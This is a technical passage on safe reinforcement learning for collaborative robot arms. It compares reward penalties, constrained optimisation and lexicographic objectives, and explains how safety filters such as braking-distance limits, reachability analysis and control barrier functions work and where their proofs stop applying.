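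More practice would help, but the learner would need a great deal of it. The standard error of the estimated penalty after $n$ hurried handovers is roughly $1{,}000{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.000001/n}$, or $1{,}000/\sqrt{n}$. To bring it down to 0.25, so that a penalty of 1 stands clearly above a gain of 0.5, the learner needs about 16 million hurried handovers. At one a minute, they would take about 30 years of non-stop work and injure about 16 people. A simulator can supply the handovers faster and without injuries, but the estimate then depends on how accurately it simulates the worker.

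Raising the penalty further gives the learner no more examples of the event. It multiplies the estimated penalty and the error in that estimate by the same factor. Designers can partly solve this by penalising something more frequent, such as hard contacts or near misses. The learner then has plenty of examples, but the designer has to know how these events relate to injuries.

### When a finite penalty is enough

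Despite these numbers, a penalty can in theory rule behaviour out. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under stated conditions, a large enough finite penalty produces exactly the same behaviour as a hard constraint.

Their setting is a machine whose current state and action fully determine its next state. Some states count as failures. The safe set contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. From any state outside it, failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. For example, an arm moving towards a hand too fast to stop in time is outside the safe set even while it is still several centimetres away.

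The proof assumes that the machine starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that failure follows within some fixed maximum time once the machine leaves the safe set. Under these assumptions, if the penalty is above a certain threshold, every optimal policy for the penalised problem avoids failure forever and earns as much reward as any safe policy could. The designer can choose any penalty above the threshold, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

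*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a similar threshold that is easy to calculate. Suppose the reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If the machine fails, it stays failed and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step from then on. Let $H$ be the largest possible number of steps between the point of no return and the failure itself.

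An unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. Its total discounted value is therefore at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

A safe action leaves the machine able to avoid failure forever, so its value is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, even if the reward is as low as possible at every step. The safe action is certain to be better if

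$$r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H < r_{\min},$$

and rearranging gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

The table applies this bound with rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and a controller that acts 100 times a second. The machine receives the penalty $C$ repeatedly, so the last column gives the equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure, $C/(1-\gamma)$.

| Steps to failure, $H$ | Time to failure | Smallest $C$ per step | Equivalent single charge |
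|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 seconds | about 0.65 | about 65 |
| 200 | 2 seconds | about 6.5 | about 650 |
| 500 | 5 seconds | about 151 | about 15,100 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay before failure, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a distant failure more than it shrinks the rewards earned on the way there. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another. For the bracket arm, that would mean applying the penalty when the arm becomes too fast to stop, rather than at contact.

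How large the penalty must be also depends on the rest of the reward, so a badly chosen reward can make a sufficient penalty too small. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the intended orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded it for being near that orbit at any speed, including speeds from which it could not recover, the penalty had to reach about 111 times the reward.

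### Where the proof stops applying

By that calculation, a single penalty of 1,000 more than outweighs a two-second delay. With the same penalty, the earlier example still had one injury every 2,000 handovers, because the handover involved chance.

In a deterministic world, an unsafe action is certain to lead to failure, so the penalty only has to outweigh a limited gain. When an action might cause harm, the optimiser multiplies the penalty by the probability of harm. However large the penalty, the optimiser will still risk it for some gain if that probability is small enough. If every action carries some risk, no strictly safe set exists, and Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to perform poorly in that case.

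In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes. They treat an action as bad if it leads to harm with probability at least $p$ even when the machine does its best afterwards. They assume that the harm arrives within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their formula gives a usable penalty only if $q\gamma^H > p$. They also note that $q$ is at most $p$. Since $\gamma^H$ is below 1, the condition then fails. It could hold only if there were a gap between the risks of good and bad actions. An arm has no such gap, because its risk rises smoothly with its speed.

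Even in a deterministic environment, the theorem applies only to exact optima. It guarantees that the true value of a safe action is higher than that of an unsafe one, but a learner compares estimates of these values. If the true values are close, a small estimation error can reverse their order. A larger penalty widens the gap, but in simulations, Thomas and colleagues found that it slowed learning as well as reducing violations.

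Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that computing the true values also requires knowing the machine's dynamics. They instead learn a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and they judge each action by the worst state in the set. If the set always includes the true next state and at least one action has a high enough worst-case value, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. In states unlike the training data, the set may have to be so wide that no action meets that threshold. The theorem does not cover the algorithm they ran, which averages over several models because judging by the worst case made exploration too cautious.

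The proof by Massiani and colleagues relies on the penalty lowering values outside the safe set without changing values inside it. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so lowering its estimate for a doomed state can also shift its estimate for a safe one nearby. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis breaks down in this case, and leave open whether any finite penalty is enough.

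They observe that engineers often get good results from penalties on real machines. Their theorem helps explain why, particularly for machines with predictable dynamics that fail soon after a mistake. The theorem does not entitle an assessor to treat a large penalty as grounds for accepting a trained network.

### What an average permits

A constraint on expected injuries stops the arm from exceeding the set limit, however much reward it would gain. But injuries below the limit carry no penalty, so the optimiser will allow injuries up to the limit if that earns more reward.

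Suppose hurrying a handover gains 0.5 in reward and adds an injury risk of 0.001, while a slow handover is harmless. If the designer allows an average of 0.0002 injuries per handover, the best policy within that limit hurries one handover in five, at random. Kushwaha and colleagues note that CMDPs can require this kind of randomness. The arm meets its limit exactly, but the worker can't predict which handovers will be fast.

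No fixed penalty produces that policy reliably. If the penalty is below 500, the optimal arm always hurries and causes five times the permitted number of injuries, and if it is above 500, the arm never hurries. At exactly 500, the expected penalty equals the gain from hurrying, so hurrying always, never or one time in five are equally good. Massiani and colleagues use a similar two-action example to show that their theorem does not extend to limits above zero.

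Many training methods for CMDPs nevertheless use a penalty, but one that changes as training goes on. The weight $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as the price of violating the constraint. The designer states the acceptable amount of harm, and the program searches for the price that achieves it.

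A limit on the average can also permit rare disasters. The arm that injures ten people in one shift out of 1,000 meets a limit of 0.01 injuries per shift. One alternative is to limit the conditional value at risk, the average cost in a chosen worst fraction of cases. In the worst 0.1% of shifts, that arm injures ten people, while the arm that causes single injuries averages one. This measure distinguishes the two arms, but it needs specialised algorithms because it does not fit the linear structure of a CMDP.

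### Setting the limit to zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that positive limits suit costs such as wear or battery use but are wrong for robots near people. They note that most research nevertheless uses positive limits, such as 25 units of cost in Safety Gymnasium, a common suite of simulated test tasks. In their view, developers have treated this algorithm setting as a statement of how much harm is acceptable.

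Wagner and colleagues require the probability of any cost, at any time, to be zero, then replace this requirement with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) whose expected cost must be zero. Because costs can't be negative, the expected cost can be zero only if every possible outcome has zero cost. With a limit of zero, limiting expected cost, limiting the probability of any injury and banning injury at every step are the same requirement.

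Ordinary Lagrangian training handles this case badly. The measured cost is never below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If it starts low, the arm may stay unsafe for a long time. If it climbs too high after early accidents, it stays there and the arm may hardly move.

An older method, constrained policy optimisation, has a different weakness. When the current policy breaks the limit and no nearby policy complies, the method ignores reward and takes the step that most reduces the violation. Wagner and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which the best policy enters a state that contains both a harmful action and a harmless, rewarding one. The quickest way to reduce the violation is to stop entering that state, so the method never learns to enter it and choose the harmless action. An arm trained this way could learn to stop offering brackets instead of learning to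 offer them gently.

SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation) requires less at each step. It calculates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve, then looks for the highest-reward change that achieves at least a fixed fraction, $\beta$, of that reduction. Suppose the arm currently causes 0.20 injuries per simulated shift, and the best small change would bring that down to 0.12. With $\beta = 0.75$, the value that Wagner and colleagues used, the next policy must cause at most 0.14. Within that limit, the update can also improve handovers.

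Wagner and colleagues prove that, with $\beta$ below 1 and a finite number of states and actions, an idealised version of this procedure converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The proof assumes that each step finds the exact best change, while the practical program estimates it from samples. Wagner and colleagues list rare cost signals and noisy estimates among the likely reasons why trained policies still violate constraints. Rare cost signals are the one-in-a-million problem again, because if no simulated worker is injured, the program measures a cost of zero and cannot reduce it further.

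### Ranking safety above every reward

SB-TRPO is designed to minimize cost first and then maximize reward, which is a lexicographic ordering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) ask what someone would have to believe about risk to want such an ordering.

The argument starts from the four assumptions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to justify maximising the expected value of a single number. Completeness means that a person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, does not change which one the person prefers. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good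 as B.

Shakerinava and colleagues drop the assumption of continuity. For the arm, continuity requires some chance of injuring the worker at which a fast handover is exactly as good as a slow, harmless one. With a gain of 0.5 for speed and a penalty of 1,000 for injury, that chance is 0.0005. A person who thinks any chance of injury, however small, makes the fast handover worse rejects continuity and cannot express this preference as one reward with one penalty.

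They replace it with an axiom named Safety First. If two gambles contain only safe outcomes, adding any chance of the unsafe outcome to one makes it worse than the other, however good its safe outcomes are. Continuity still applies among safe outcomes. From these assumptions they prove that representing the preferences requires exactly two numbers for each outcome. A safe outcome has the value $(0, u)$, where $u$ is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has the value $(-1, 0)$. The average of the first number is the probability of safety minus one, and it decides the comparison unless two gambles are equally safe.

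The extension to sequences of decisions assumes that past events do not change a person's preferences about the future. Under a further condition on discounting, a finite problem then has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. CMDPs guarantee neither property. A robot arm with lexicographic objectives would not need to hurry one handover in five at random.

Real risks are almost never exactly equal, so reward would almost never affect the choice. If one movement carries a risk of 0.00000010 and another 0.00000011, reward has no influence. Taken literally, the rule would probably keep the arm still, since every handover carries some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the ordering suits only objectives that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

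The lexicographic ordering becomes more practical if "unsafe" means breaking a stated limit, such as a maximum speed of 0.25 m/s near a hand. Many policies may never break the limit, so they tie on safety and reward decides between them. A constraint that allows no violations then selects the same policies. If every policy sometimes breaks the limit, the constrained problem has no solution, but the lexicographic ordering still selects the least dangerous policy.

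### Objections to replacing penalties with constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They are writing about neural networks in general, where such requirements can concern memory use and fairness as well as safety.

In some problems, no penalty weight gives the right answer. Suppose we want to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. A penalised version minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which keeps $\sin x$ further below the limit than necessary and gives the worst possible value of the objective. If $c = 1$, both ends are minima, and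 $\arcsin \epsilon$ is still not optimal. This does not conflict with the theorem by Massiani and colleagues, which covers a limit of zero on failures in a deterministic system.

A suitable penalty can also take many attempts to find. In one example, developers wanted to remove at least half of a network's connections, but no more than necessary. They needed seven full training runs to find an acceptable penalty, while a constrained method could meet the target in one. In another, Ramirez and colleagues needed a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 came within a point. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

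Their argument about accountability matters most for assurance. An inspector can check a claim that the arm injures at most one person in a million handovers, but a penalty of 1,000 gives no injury rate to check. A developer who reduces the penalty to 800 has relaxed the safety requirement, but colleagues may mistake the change for routine tuning.

One of the five objections Ramirez and colleagues answer is that a penalty sometimes describes the problem better. They agree that it does when the quantity is a preference with no clear threshold. The smoothness of the arm's movement might be an example, as long as a jerk does not endanger anyone.

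Two more objections are that penalties fit into existing training programs and that they often work well enough. Ramirez and colleagues reply to the first that a Lagrangian method uses nearly the same program, and that it added about 5% and 2% to the running time in their two timing tests. They reply to the second that an acceptable compromise is different from meeting a requirement. The second reply is convincing if the requirement is fixed. Developers who are still deciding how much risk to tolerate may learn from trying several penalties, provided they then state the limit they have chosen.

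The fourth objection is that constrained problems are hard to solve. Training can swing between breaking the limit and being too cautious, and the program must estimate the cost from samples. Ramirez and colleagues answer that the penalised problem is just as noisy, and that the difficulty is a reason to develop better constrained methods.

Mestres and colleagues show how much data a guarantee can take. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the amount by which a policy breaks its constraint during training stays within a bound that depends on two things: systematic bias in the estimates, and an error that shrinks as the number of trial episodes grows. For a limit on the probability of any violation, their formula requires at least

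$$N = \frac{2\ln(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes before each update, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted sampling error and $\bar\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\bar\delta = 0.05$, that is about 8.8 million episodes for a single update. If each episode is one handover, an error of 0.001 is still twice the risk that the penalty of 1,000 made worthwhile. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer episodes may be enough in practice. Mestres and colleagues trained working controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone with this method, though they acknowledge that the practical version did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

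The last objection is that a policy may satisfy a constraint in training and break it in use. Ramirez and colleagues respond that penalties have the same weakness. If so, the objection is no reason to prefer penalties, but the policy may still be unsafe for a worker whose gloves and reactions were absent from the training data. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their method with safeguards that operate while the machine is running.

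## Safety filters and what their proofs cover

A safety filter checks every action the policy proposes and replaces dangerous ones before they reach the motors. The safety argument concerns the filter, so the policy can be any trained network, however opaque. The filter restores some of the protection that factories lost when they removed the fences around their machines, but its boundary has to move with the worker.

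*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The monitor tests whether a proposed action would keep the machine safe. The fallback policy supplies an action that would keep it safe, such as braking hard. The intervention rule sends the proposed action to the motors if it passes the test, and otherwise sends either the fallback action or the nearest action that passes. This process repeats at every control step.

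An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which a violation is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the basic problem of safety-critical control. Engineers therefore first compute a safe set, in which every state has at least one available action that keeps the machine in the set. The filter makes sure the machine always takes such an action, so a machine that starts in the set never leaves it.

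### A braking distance becomes a speed limit

Factories already use a simple filter of this kind, called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must stay far enough from a person to stop before contact. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, puts the formulas for this distance in a normative annex, which makes them mandatory.

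Suppose the arm moves towards the worker at speed $v$, starts braking after a reaction time $T$, and slows at a rate $a$. The worker walks towards the arm at speed $w$. The arm takes $T + v/a$ seconds to stop, so the two need a separation of

$$S(v) = w\Big(T + \frac{v}{a}\Big) + vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} + C,$$

where $C$ is an allowance for measurement error, set to zero here.

An arm that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 0.6 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s. In that time, a worker approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m. The arm covers 0.15 m before the brakes act and 0.375 m while they do, so together they cover about 1.49 m. From 0.5 m/s, the arm stops in 0.27 seconds and the total is about 0.52 m. The worker's walking accounts for about 65% of the distance in the fast case and 82% in the slow one.

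Solving the equation for speed gives the fastest the arm may move when the worker is at distance $d$:

$$v_{\max}(d) = \sqrt{w^2 + (aT)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - aT - w.$$

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give an equivalent formula for the standard industrial method. With the numbers above, it produces these limits:

| Distance to the worker | Fastest permitted approach |
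|---|---|
| 1.49 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 1.04 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.52 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.33 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.16 m | 0 |

If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s with the worker one metre away, the filter sends 1.04 m/s to the motors. Multiplying the reward for a quick handover by a thousand would not change that speed, because the formula does not include the reward. Under the penalty of 1,000, by contrast, a gain of 0.5 was enough to outweigh a one-in-2,000 chance of injury.

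The limit works only if the arm can slow down as quickly as the limit falls. When the arm moves at its limit and the worker keeps walking, the gap shrinks by $v + w$ metres per second, and the limit falls at a rate of

$$a\,\frac{v+w}{v+w+aT}.$$

This is always less than $a$. At 1.5 m/s it is about 2.7 m/s², and the brakes can provide 3 m/s². Every permitted state therefore has an action that leads to another permitted state, so the permitted states form a safe set.

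The formula would also prevent the arm from handing anything over, because it requires a complete stop at 16 cm. For tasks that involve touch, the standard instead uses power and force limiting. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that this method lets a moving robot touch a person if the energy it transfers stays below a threshold for the body part it touches. A filter for the bracket arm would probably need separation limits for the worker's head and force limits for the receiving hand.

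### Reachability: a game against the worst case

The braking problem had only two variables, a distance and a speed. A six-joint arm has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint, and the worker adds more. Engineers have several ways of finding a safe set for such a machine.

Reachability analysis treats safety as a game between the controller and an opponent who controls everything else. For the arm, the opponent chooses how the worker moves, within stated limits. Let $l(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance between arm and worker minus the minimum allowed, so that a negative margin means failure. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as possible. It satisfies

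$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\,l(x),\; \max_u \min_w V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f$ gives the next state after the controller's action $u$ and the opponent's move $w$.

A program can solve this equation by dividing the possible states into a grid, setting $V$ equal to $l$ everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly. The first pass lowers the value of states one step from an unavoidable collision, the second lowers the value of states two steps away, and so on until the values stop changing. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest possible safe set. The filter doesn't change the policy's actions well inside this set, but at the edge it takes the action with the highest value instead.

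The result doesn't depend on guessing what the worker will do, because the opponent is more hostile than any real worker. The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points per dimension, five dimensions need ten billion cells and twelve need $10^{24}$. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six continuous dimensions.

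### Barrier functions: slowing down near the edge

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The machine may approach the edge, but ever more slowly as it gets closer. At the edge itself, $h$ may not fall at all.

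At each control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_u \;\|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The filter selects the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the inequality. For many machines, finding this action is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve in real time.

In the braking example, $h = d - S(v)$ and $u$ is the arm's acceleration towards the worker. The inequality becomes

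$$u \le a\,\frac{\alpha h - v - w}{v + w + aT}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second and the arm moving at 1.5 m/s, the filter lets the arm accelerate at up to 1.7 m/s² when the worker is four metres away. It requires very slight braking at three metres and braking of 2.5 m/s² at 1.6 metres. The arm slows gradually, whereas a filter that acted only at the edge would brake suddenly. With $\alpha = 5$, the arm could still accelerate at three metres but would brake harder later.

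The optimisation is easy, but there is no general method for finding $h$. Wang and colleagues tried several constructions on a simulated car that was simple enough for them to compute the true safe set. One common type of hand-derived barrier function had a false-safe rate (unsafe states classed as safe) of 25.5%, and the car crashed in 32 of 100 runs. That function accounted only for the edge of the track, and the filter ignored the limits on the car's acceleration and turning. The car did not meet the conditions of the theorem about barrier functions, so the theorem did not guarantee its safety.

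### Predictive filters and shields

Some filters have no explicit safe set and instead make a new plan at every step. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) analyses each control signal in real time and either applies or modifies it. A common version keeps a backup manoeuvre ready. For example, before a robot arm makes a proposed movement, a program simulates that movement followed by full braking. If the simulated arm stops clear of the worker, the real arm makes the movement and the program stores the braking plan. Otherwise, the arm follows the plan stored at the previous step.

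The proof is by induction. The arm begins with a working backup plan and accepts a new action only if another working plan will exist afterwards, so it always has a way to stop, provided the simulation is accurate. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues point out that the backup needs no proof in advance, because the program checks it at every step. But the simulation may take too long, and a policy that does not account for safety may trigger the backup constantly. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods by the states in which each does not override the policy.

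Shields apply the same idea to a finite list of situations. An engineer might describe the arm's speed as slow or fast and the worker as far, near or touching, then write the rule "never touching while fast" in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or eventually happen. A program marks the forbidden situation. If the worker can reach the arm before it slows down, "near and fast" is also unsafe, so the program marks that too. It continues until it finds no more, and the shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked situation. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, regard the need for prior information about the system as a key drawback. The proof covers only the finite list, so somebody also has to show that every real movement of the arm matches a transition in the list.

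### What filtering costs in performance

A proof by Oh and colleagues shows that, in the long run, a good enough safety filter neither makes a machine too cautious nor gets in the way of its learning. Many engineers complain that filters do both.

In one formulation, a perfect filter always outputs an action that keeps the machine in the largest safe set, and it leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged if that action already does so. This formulation treats the filter as part of the environment, so the policy learns in a world where proposing a dangerous action leads to a safe one.

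The theorem has three parts. First, every trajectory stays safe during training, whichever learning algorithm the developer uses. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered problem. Third, a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered problem is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's reward, as long as it runs through the same filter after deployment.

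The filter makes any policy safe and leaves policies that were already safe unchanged. The filtered policies are therefore exactly the safe ones, so the best filtered policy is also the best safe policy.

The theorem uses the best safe policy as its baseline, so it does not show that safety has no effect on reward. If the worker is one metre away and the limit is 1.04 m/s, the arm still loses any extra reward it could have gained by moving at 1.5 m/s. The theorem shows that enforcing the limit with a filter causes no further loss.

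Oh and colleagues assume that training always starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the world responds to actions the same way throughout, and that a perfect filter exists. The assumption of unchanging responses fails if a worker comes to trust the arm and reaches in earlier. The arm could still be safe if the new behaviour stayed within the modelled limits, but the result about optimal performance would no longer apply.

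The filter also has to stay on the machine after training. A policy trained with the filter may learn to propose full speed at every step, because the filter reduces unsafe speeds and the policy loses no reward. The policy may then never learn to slow down by itself, so it could be unsafe if someone later removes the filter or loosens it to raise output.

In simulation, Oh and colleagues used a filter that checked whether a small car could still stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, while a filter that relied on a learned estimate of $V$ allowed some. Neither filter met the theorem's definition of perfect.

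Real filters can be far more restrictive than the theorem assumes. Parma and colleagues compared three controllers for an industrial arm in a 15,000-second simulation, using the same recorded human movements for each. With the standard separation filter, the arm completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. That filter assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at a constant speed, so it kept stopping the arm. With their own controller, which uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and robot during a stop, the arm completed 789 laps.

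A third controller used a similar prediction in a plain barrier filter and completed 994 laps, but it reached only 63% of the points on its route. It avoided the person by swerving, sometimes into the operator's workspace. The filter chooses the nearest safe command, but the movement may still surprise people nearby.

The complaint is fair about many filters. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes it about barrier filters with fixed, hand-tuned settings. But a larger safe set does not always make a machine faster. When Wang and colleagues filtered a racing controller with the exact largest safe set, the car passed an average of 80 gates. With a learned barrier function that wrongly rejected about 37% of safe states, it passed 90 without a crash. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the controller was already fixed and had not learned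 to drive with either filter.

Relaxing a filter without a new safety analysis is risky. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a racing study with human drivers, notes that less conservative methods without such an analysis often lead to more failures.

### When an assumption is wrong

All these proofs have the form "if these conditions hold, the machine stays in the safe set". When a condition fails, the proof gives no estimate of how bad the result will be.

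The bound on human motion matters most in the braking example. Suppose the arm is moving at its permitted 1.04 m/s with the worker one metre away, and the worker runs towards it at 2.5 m/s instead of the assumed 1.6 m/s. The arm would need a gap of 1.40 m to stop before they met. They would collide about 0.3 seconds later, with the arm still moving at 0.44 m/s. Raising the bound to 2.5 m/s would prevent this, but it would limit the arm to about 0.7 m/s at one metre.

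Parma and colleagues saw a milder version on a real arm. When the person approached quickly, the predicted gap fell below the required minimum while the arm was still moving towards them. The controller braked and then reversed the arm, but the arm's limited acceleration delayed its response. They suggest increasing $C$ to allow for such errors, which would lose some of the speed they had gained.

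The proofs also assume that the filter knows the true state of the world, but it receives only an estimate from sensors. If a camera image is 0.2 seconds older than the designer assumed, an arm at 1.5 m/s and a worker at 1.6 m/s may be 0.62 m closer together than the filter calculates. If a car door hides the worker completely, the filter will permit full speed. *Physical AI* (2026) lists up-to-date state estimates and justified bounds on their uncertainty among the things a filter needs besides a correct optimisation. Parma and colleagues used a stereo camera to track 18 points on the person's body and a combined radar and camera sensor to confirm their position.

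A wrong model of the machine has a similar effect. An arm may brake at 3 m/s² with an empty gripper but at only 2 m/s² with a heavy part. At 1.5 m/s, this difference raises the required separation from 1.49 m to 2.07 m, so a filter using the empty-gripper figure will brake more than half a metre too late.

A safety filter prevents only the failures it was designed to prevent. A filter that checks only the distance between the robot's arm and the worker will not stop the gripper from dropping a bracket on the worker's foot.

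### Safe sets that a network has learned

Because grids are impractical for complex machines, researchers increasingly train neural networks to approximate the safe set. The filter meant to make a learned policy trustworthy then depends on a learned component itself.

Lunardi and colleagues warn that all guarantees disappear if the approximate set is not exactly control invariant, meaning that it contains a state from which every action leads out of the set. A conservative approximation can still have this problem. If the network leaves out even a few safe states, a neighbouring state may have no action left that stays in the set.

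Testing can quantify the remaining error. Wang and colleagues describe sampling starting states from the learned set, simulating the machine from each one and counting the failures. For a more realistic racing car, they used a million starting states and simulated two seconds of driving from each. They found, with near certainty, that at most 1% of states in the certified region led to failure within that time. An assessor could use this figure, but 1% is a high rate for a machine near people, and it applies only to the simulator and sampling method used. Other methods cover the worst case, but they need known dynamics or other conditions, such as a limit on how sharply the network's output can change.

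Lunardi and colleagues try to make the guarantee depend less on having an exact set. They use controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, and prove that some of these remain safe even if the arm has to leave the set briefly, provided it can return within the planned steps. They also add a safe-abort procedure, for which the network learns the states from which the arm can stop in time. Each plan must pass through one of these states, and if the computer later fails to find a new plan, the arm follows the old one to that state and then stops.

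The abort is safe if every state in the learned set allows a stop and the computer can calculate that stop in time. The proof also assumes an accurate model and no disturbances. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the conditions on the learned set in practice. Their program did not require each plan to meet the learned condition exactly, because that requirement caused many unnecessary aborts.

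The researchers ran 400 simulations of an arm reaching for targets near a ball and the floor. They scored controllers on a combination of distance from the target and effort, with lower scores being better. A simple controller that required every plan to end at a standstill never failed, but its score was more than 30% above the lowest achievable. The best learned version failed in fewer than 2% of tasks after the researchers lowered the network's speed limits by more than 30%, and its score was up to about 18% above the lowest achievable. The ball was stationary, so these simulations did not test whether the controllers could avoid a moving obstacle such as a worker's hand.

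### When no safe action is left

A filter also works only if at least one available action satisfies its constraints. The barrier inequality may require harder braking than the motors can provide, or two limits may conflict, as when an arm must move away from one worker but another is standing behind it. Kushwaha and Biron list feasibility and deadlock, in which the machine gets stuck, among the open problems for barrier filters.

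When a safety filter can't find a solution, it usually takes a fixed emergency action. The main controller of Parma and colleagues brakes as hard as it can when no solution exists. If the computer runs out of time, the arm repeats its previous command. These timeouts occurred in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. An arm moving at 1.5 m/s travels three millimetres in each two-millisecond cycle.

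Braking is a good emergency action for an arm on a fixed base, but an exoskeleton that freezes mid-stride may cause the fall it was meant to prevent. Its designers need a different fallback, and the safety proof depends on that fallback working for every wearer.

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, consider a machine that runs out of safe options because its model is too uncertain. Their filter normally accepts an action only if a pessimistic estimate of its effect on $h$ passes the test. When no action passes, the machine takes the one with the best optimistic estimate, measures what happens and updates its model. The action may restore a safe option, and even if it doesn't, the measurement reduces the model's uncertainty.

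They prove that, with high probability, the machine regains a safe action before it reaches the edge of the safe set. They assume a valid barrier function, an action that always satisfies it with some margin, known bounds on how complicated the dynamics can be, and sufficiently fast measurements. They tested the method only in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter. It seems less suitable for a machine working beside people, because it learns a fixed relation between the machine's state, its action and what happens next, and people don't always respond to the same movement in the same way.

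### Policies that are safe by construction

Zhao and colleagues build the limit into the policy itself by adding a final layer to the network. This layer leaves the network's output alone if it satisfies the barrier inequality and otherwise moves it to a permitted action. The network can learn how cautiously to approach the edge of the safe set, and the machine doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem while it runs. The guarantee, like that of a separate filter, still depends on someone supplying a valid barrier function and on every state having at least one permitted action.

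Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, restrict the learner further. Their policy only chooses which controller runs at each moment, from a short list that engineers have analysed in advance, and never commands the motors directly. A bracket arm could choose among five approved handover motions in the same way. An assessor would find this much easier to examine than a free-form network, but the arm could never learn a better motion outside those five.

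In tests on a simulated quadcopter learning to hover, every policy evaluated stayed within its safety limits. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that the planned path changes smoothly enough. It also doesn't fully cover switches between controllers, because it establishes a separate safe region for each one, and a quadcopter inside one controller's region may be outside the next one's when the policy switches. Switching quickly between controllers that are each stable on their own can even make the system unstable. To cover every possible sequence of choices, engineers would need to find a single region that works for all the controllers, or limit how often the policy may switch.

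## Simulation tests of safe learning methods

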